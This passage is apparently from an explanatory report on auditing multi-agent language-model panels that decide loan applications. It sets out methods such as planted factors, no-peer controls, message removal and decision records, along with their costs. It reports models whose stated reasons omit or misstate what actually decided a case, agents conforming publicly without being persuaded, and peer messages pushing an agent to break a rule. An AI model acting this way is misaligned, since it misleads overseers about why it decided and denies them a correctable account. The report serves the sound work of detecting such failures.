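The auditor can conclude that the mistakes in the letter lowered the panel's approval rate and that the transcripts rarely mention them. If the estimate of 15 points is accurate, the mistakes decided the outcome in at least 15% of cases. Even if all the mentions came from those cases, at least 12% of transcripts would omit the deciding factor. At the lower end of the interval, the 12% minimum falls to about 2%. The audit is therefore strong evidence that some transcripts omit a deciding factor, but weak evidence of how many do.

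The test also can't identify which transcripts those are, or show that the reasons in them had no effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) reports a similar test on single models that decided loan applications. In one example, Gemma 3 12B read two versions of an application from someone with a credit score of 584. It rejected the version with grammatical errors, citing the low score. It approved the version in flawless English, noting the same score but citing the applicant's low debts. The credit score may have contributed to the rejection, with the errors affecting how much weight the model gave it.

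To find out whether the discussion contributed to the bias, the auditor can decide each application by the majority of the agents' first votes. If this would have approved 60% of applications with fluent letters and 47% of the others, 13 points of the 15-point gap existed before any agent read a peer's message. The remaining two points could easily be due to chance.

The figure of 3% depends on what counts as a mention. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor only when the model used it to justify its decision, not when the model merely repeated it from the application. They also counted explicit dismissals, such as a statement that religion was not a factor. An auditor should count dismissals separately, because denying a factor that changed the decision is worse than leaving it out. When mentions are this rare, a person should also check them. The best automatic detectors they tested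 were right about 90% of the time, so false alarms could easily outnumber real mentions.

### What a null result would mean

If the panel had instead approved 56% of applications with fluent letters and 53% of the others, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −7 to 13 points. This result would be compatible with no effect or with an effect large enough to change the outcome for one applicant in eight.

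An audit with 200 applications per version would miss a real effect of 10 percentage points about half the time. Arcuschin and colleagues used up to 2,500 applications, and the effects they found on loan decisions were all between 1.5 and 6 points. The smaller audit would detect even the largest of these less than a quarter of the time.

Running each application in both versions lets the auditor detect smaller effects, because differences between applicants cancel out. With 200 separate applications per version, an effect has to be about 14 points for the auditor to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate a minimum of 8.9 points when the same 200 applications are used in both versions, assuming that the two decisions differ in 20% of pairs. If chance variation in the panel's decisions raises that share to 40%, the minimum rises to about 12.5 points.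 Testing many factors also raises the minimum, because each factor then needs stronger evidence to rule out a chance result.

To claim that the letter has no important effect, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the whole interval lies within a margin chosen in advance. Zhang and Emu used a margin of one percentage point in their study of messages between agents, and none of the intervals they plotted fit within it. If the bank considers effects under 5 points negligible and the letter truly has no effect, the auditor would need about 1,700 applications per version to have a good chance of showing this. The auditor would have good evidence that the letter was correctly left out of the transcripts only if the interval fell within the margin.

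### Removing and swapping messages

The auditor now returns to J's change of vote. Because the votes of G and H cancel out, J's vote decided the case, and the auditor can hold the other two fixed and rerun J alone. Here are the results of 100 reruns with each version of the messages:

| What J reads before its second vote | Times J rejects the loan |
|---|---|
| Messages from G and H | 88 |
| H's message only | 82 |
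| G's message only | 85 |
| No messages | 24 |
| Both messages, without the missed payment | 31 |
| Two messages about another application | 27 |
| A message that J wrote itself about this application | 29 |

Deleting G's message lowers the number of rejections by only 6, which could be chance. But G's message alone raises rejections to 85, from 24 with no messages. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) calls the effect of deleting a message its *necessity* and the effect of that message alone its *sufficiency*.

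G's message has low necessity and high sufficiency because H made the same point. It is therefore wrong to claim either that J would have kept its first vote without G's message or that the message had no influence. Chidichimo tested larger groups of redundant messages in scripted conversations that led an agent to break a rule. When three messages each gave enough support for the violation, deleting only the most necessary one left the violation rate at 99%. Deleting the whole group that Chidichimo's method selected reduced the rate to 10%.

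A deletion that changes the outcome may still give an incomplete explanation. Chidichimo tested the method on two tasks not used to set its thresholds. Deleting the messages it identified cut violations to 8%, but it identified exactly the right messages in only 65% of cases with a redundant pair.

The last three rows of the table test what in the messages mattered. J seldom rejects the loan when the messages leave out the missed payment, so its stated reason passes this test. Giving J a message it wrote itself controls for the benefit of thinking about the application again. Zhang and Emu included a similar control, and on arithmetic word problems Qwen3-4B did no worse with its own message than with another agent's.

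The auditor could also change G's verdict to "approve" and leave the reasons unchanged. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that such edits, which changed only the final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion, had a statistically significant effect on the reader's answer in four of the nine combinations tested. If J followed G's altered verdict despite the missed payment, it would be responding more to the verdict than to the argument.

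### What each method costs

Each discussion on this panel takes six model calls, so the 400 discussions with a planted factor need 2,400. The private votes need another 1,200, the no-peer control 600 and J's reruns 700, for a total of 4,900 calls. Access to the model's weights would allow more tests than these, while having only the transcript would allow far fewer.

| Access | Method | Failure it detects | Failure it misses | Cost |
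|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Look for contradictions and dropped objections | A final report that doesn't match the discussion | Any cause that nobody wrote down | A few minutes or model calls per case |
| Transcript only | Compare initial and final answers | Credit given to a discussion that changed no votes | False reasons for the initial answers | Almost nothing |
| Ability to rerun | Private answers | Agreement that is only public | Why an agent holds its private answer | One short call per agent and round |
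| Ability to rerun | No-peer control | Changes wrongly credited to peers | Which part of a message mattered | Somewhat less than the debate |
| Ability to rerun | Planted factor | A cause that the reasons omit | Factors nobody thought to vary | Hundreds or thousands of discussions |
| Ability to rerun | Removing or swapping messages | Credit given to a message that had no effect | Redundant messages, if removed one at a time | About 100 reruns per version |
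| Model weights | Reading activations | A premise the agent represents but doesn't state | Whether the agent believes or uses it | Little computing, much preparation |
| Model weights | Blocking or changing activations | Influence that an agent's stated reasons hide | Routes the intervention doesn't reach | Specialist work for each model |

Reading a transcript can catch some serious faults. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) checks whether an incorrect consensus suppresses a correct minority view in panels of medical agents. It excludes one system from this check because that system only counts votes and writes no final explanation that could omit a minority view.

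Planting factors is usually the most expensive of the methods that require only reruns, because detecting small effects takes large samples. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that testing 100 candidate factors on 1,000 applications with one model costs roughly $90 to $550, depending mostly on the model's price. A panel would need six calls for every call a single model makes. Their method has a language model propose the factors, which reduces the risk of overlooking one but doesn't remove it.

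An auditor can sometimes use an open model in place of a commercial one to choose which messages to remove. Chidichimo used Llama-3.3-70B to score messages that other agents had read in a scheduling task, where some participants falsely claimed that a colleague was away. When the original agents answered again without the selected messages, the share of false answers fell from 58% to 2%. The evidence is this change in the agents' own answers, since the open model was used only to choose which messages to test.

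### Reading results that seem to conflict

J's stated reason passed its test, but the panel's reasons failed because they omitted the effect of the covering letter. Both results can be right, because grammatical mistakes in the letter might have made G more likely to reject the loan at the start, and J might still have switched because of the missed payment.

It would be more puzzling if private votes changed during the discussion but deleting messages had no effect. The auditor should check the simplest explanations first. The no-peer control shows how many agents would have changed their votes anyway, and private votes taken before the discussion show how much the format contributes. If neither accounts for the changes, the auditor should delete all the messages that make the same point, not just one. In a longer discussion, an agent may also have repeated a peer's argument in its own earlier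 message, so the rerun has to start before the agent first read that argument.

Effects can also cancel out across cases, as they did in Hao and colleagues' majority votes. The auditor can check for this by counting changes in each direction, as in the no-peer table, and by rerunning the same cases several times.

If messages change public votes but not private ones, the agents may be complying without being persuaded. The messages would still explain the outcome, because the panel counts public votes, but any claim that an agent was convinced would be doubtful.

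An agent doesn't necessarily believe the premises its activations represent, such as those Ni and Zou found, so activations that seem to contradict a private answer may not actually do so. When methods disagree about what caused an outcome, the auditor should give most weight to experiments that changed something and measured the outcome. Private answers and activation readings are better used to decide what to change next.

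### Records that make later checks easier

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, describes a system in which four agents with different roles end every discussion with a *decision packet*. The packet contains:

- the chosen option and the rationale for it;
- objections that the agents did not resolve;
- a minority report with the dissenters' reasons and confidence;
- next steps;
- conditions for reopening the decision.

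The minority report resembles a published dissent, which most multi-agent systems lack. An auditor could test it as a rival account and use the unresolved objections to choose which factors to vary. The packet also records whether the agents converged or a fallback rule chose the option, as the rule did in 51% of sessions. For those sessions, an explanation that leaves out the rule would be incomplete.

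In tests on 45 tasks, every session produced a packet and 98% produced a minority report. None of the comparison systems produced one, but they had no step that called for it. The system used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent and scored lower on quality, averaging 8.24 out of 10 compared with 8.84. Prakash did not test whether the rationales were faithful. In the published outline, the program selects the winning option first and then builds a rationale for it, so the rationale could easily be a post-hoc rationalization.

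Other formats record the procedure instead of the arguments. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes tamper-evident logs of each objection, the support for a proposal in each round and the condition that ended the discussion. Jiang and colleagues propose a *trace-audit card*, which must record what agents see when they speak, how the system handles invalid answers and how many cases each statistic covers. It must also include the exact prompts or a note that they are unavailable. In their own card, Jiang and colleagues list the prompts as unavailable, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly.

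Developers sometimes describe a stored run as "replayable", which can mean either that the system returns the model's saved responses or that it calls the model again. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) returns saved responses when a request is repeated and calls the model again when someone edits a prompt. Replaying saved responses shows that the log is complete, but only new calls can show whether the model would make the same decision again. *NovaFabric* (2026) separates these functions into different replay modes and treats rerunning a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. Shah's replay tool reports how often a rerun reproduces the recorded action, and any audit of a hosted model should include this figure.

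A more ambitious approach makes the record determine the decision. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) uses graphs in which arguments, each with a numerical strength, support or attack a recommendation. Anyone can then delete an argument and recalculate the result. But if a language model supplies the arguments or their strengths, a hidden factor such as the quality of the covering letter could still influence them.

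No experiment seems to have shown that any of these formats makes explanations more faithful. Wan and colleagues suggest shared lists of evidence and explicit tracking of caveats, but leave them for future work. The bank could test decision records by having a random half of its panels write one and varying the covering letter in both halves. About 200 discussions in each half would probably be enough to detect a rise from 3% to 10% in the share of explanations that mention the letter. The test should also include a factor known to have no effect, because a form with questions about every possible influence might lead agents to cite influences that made no difference.
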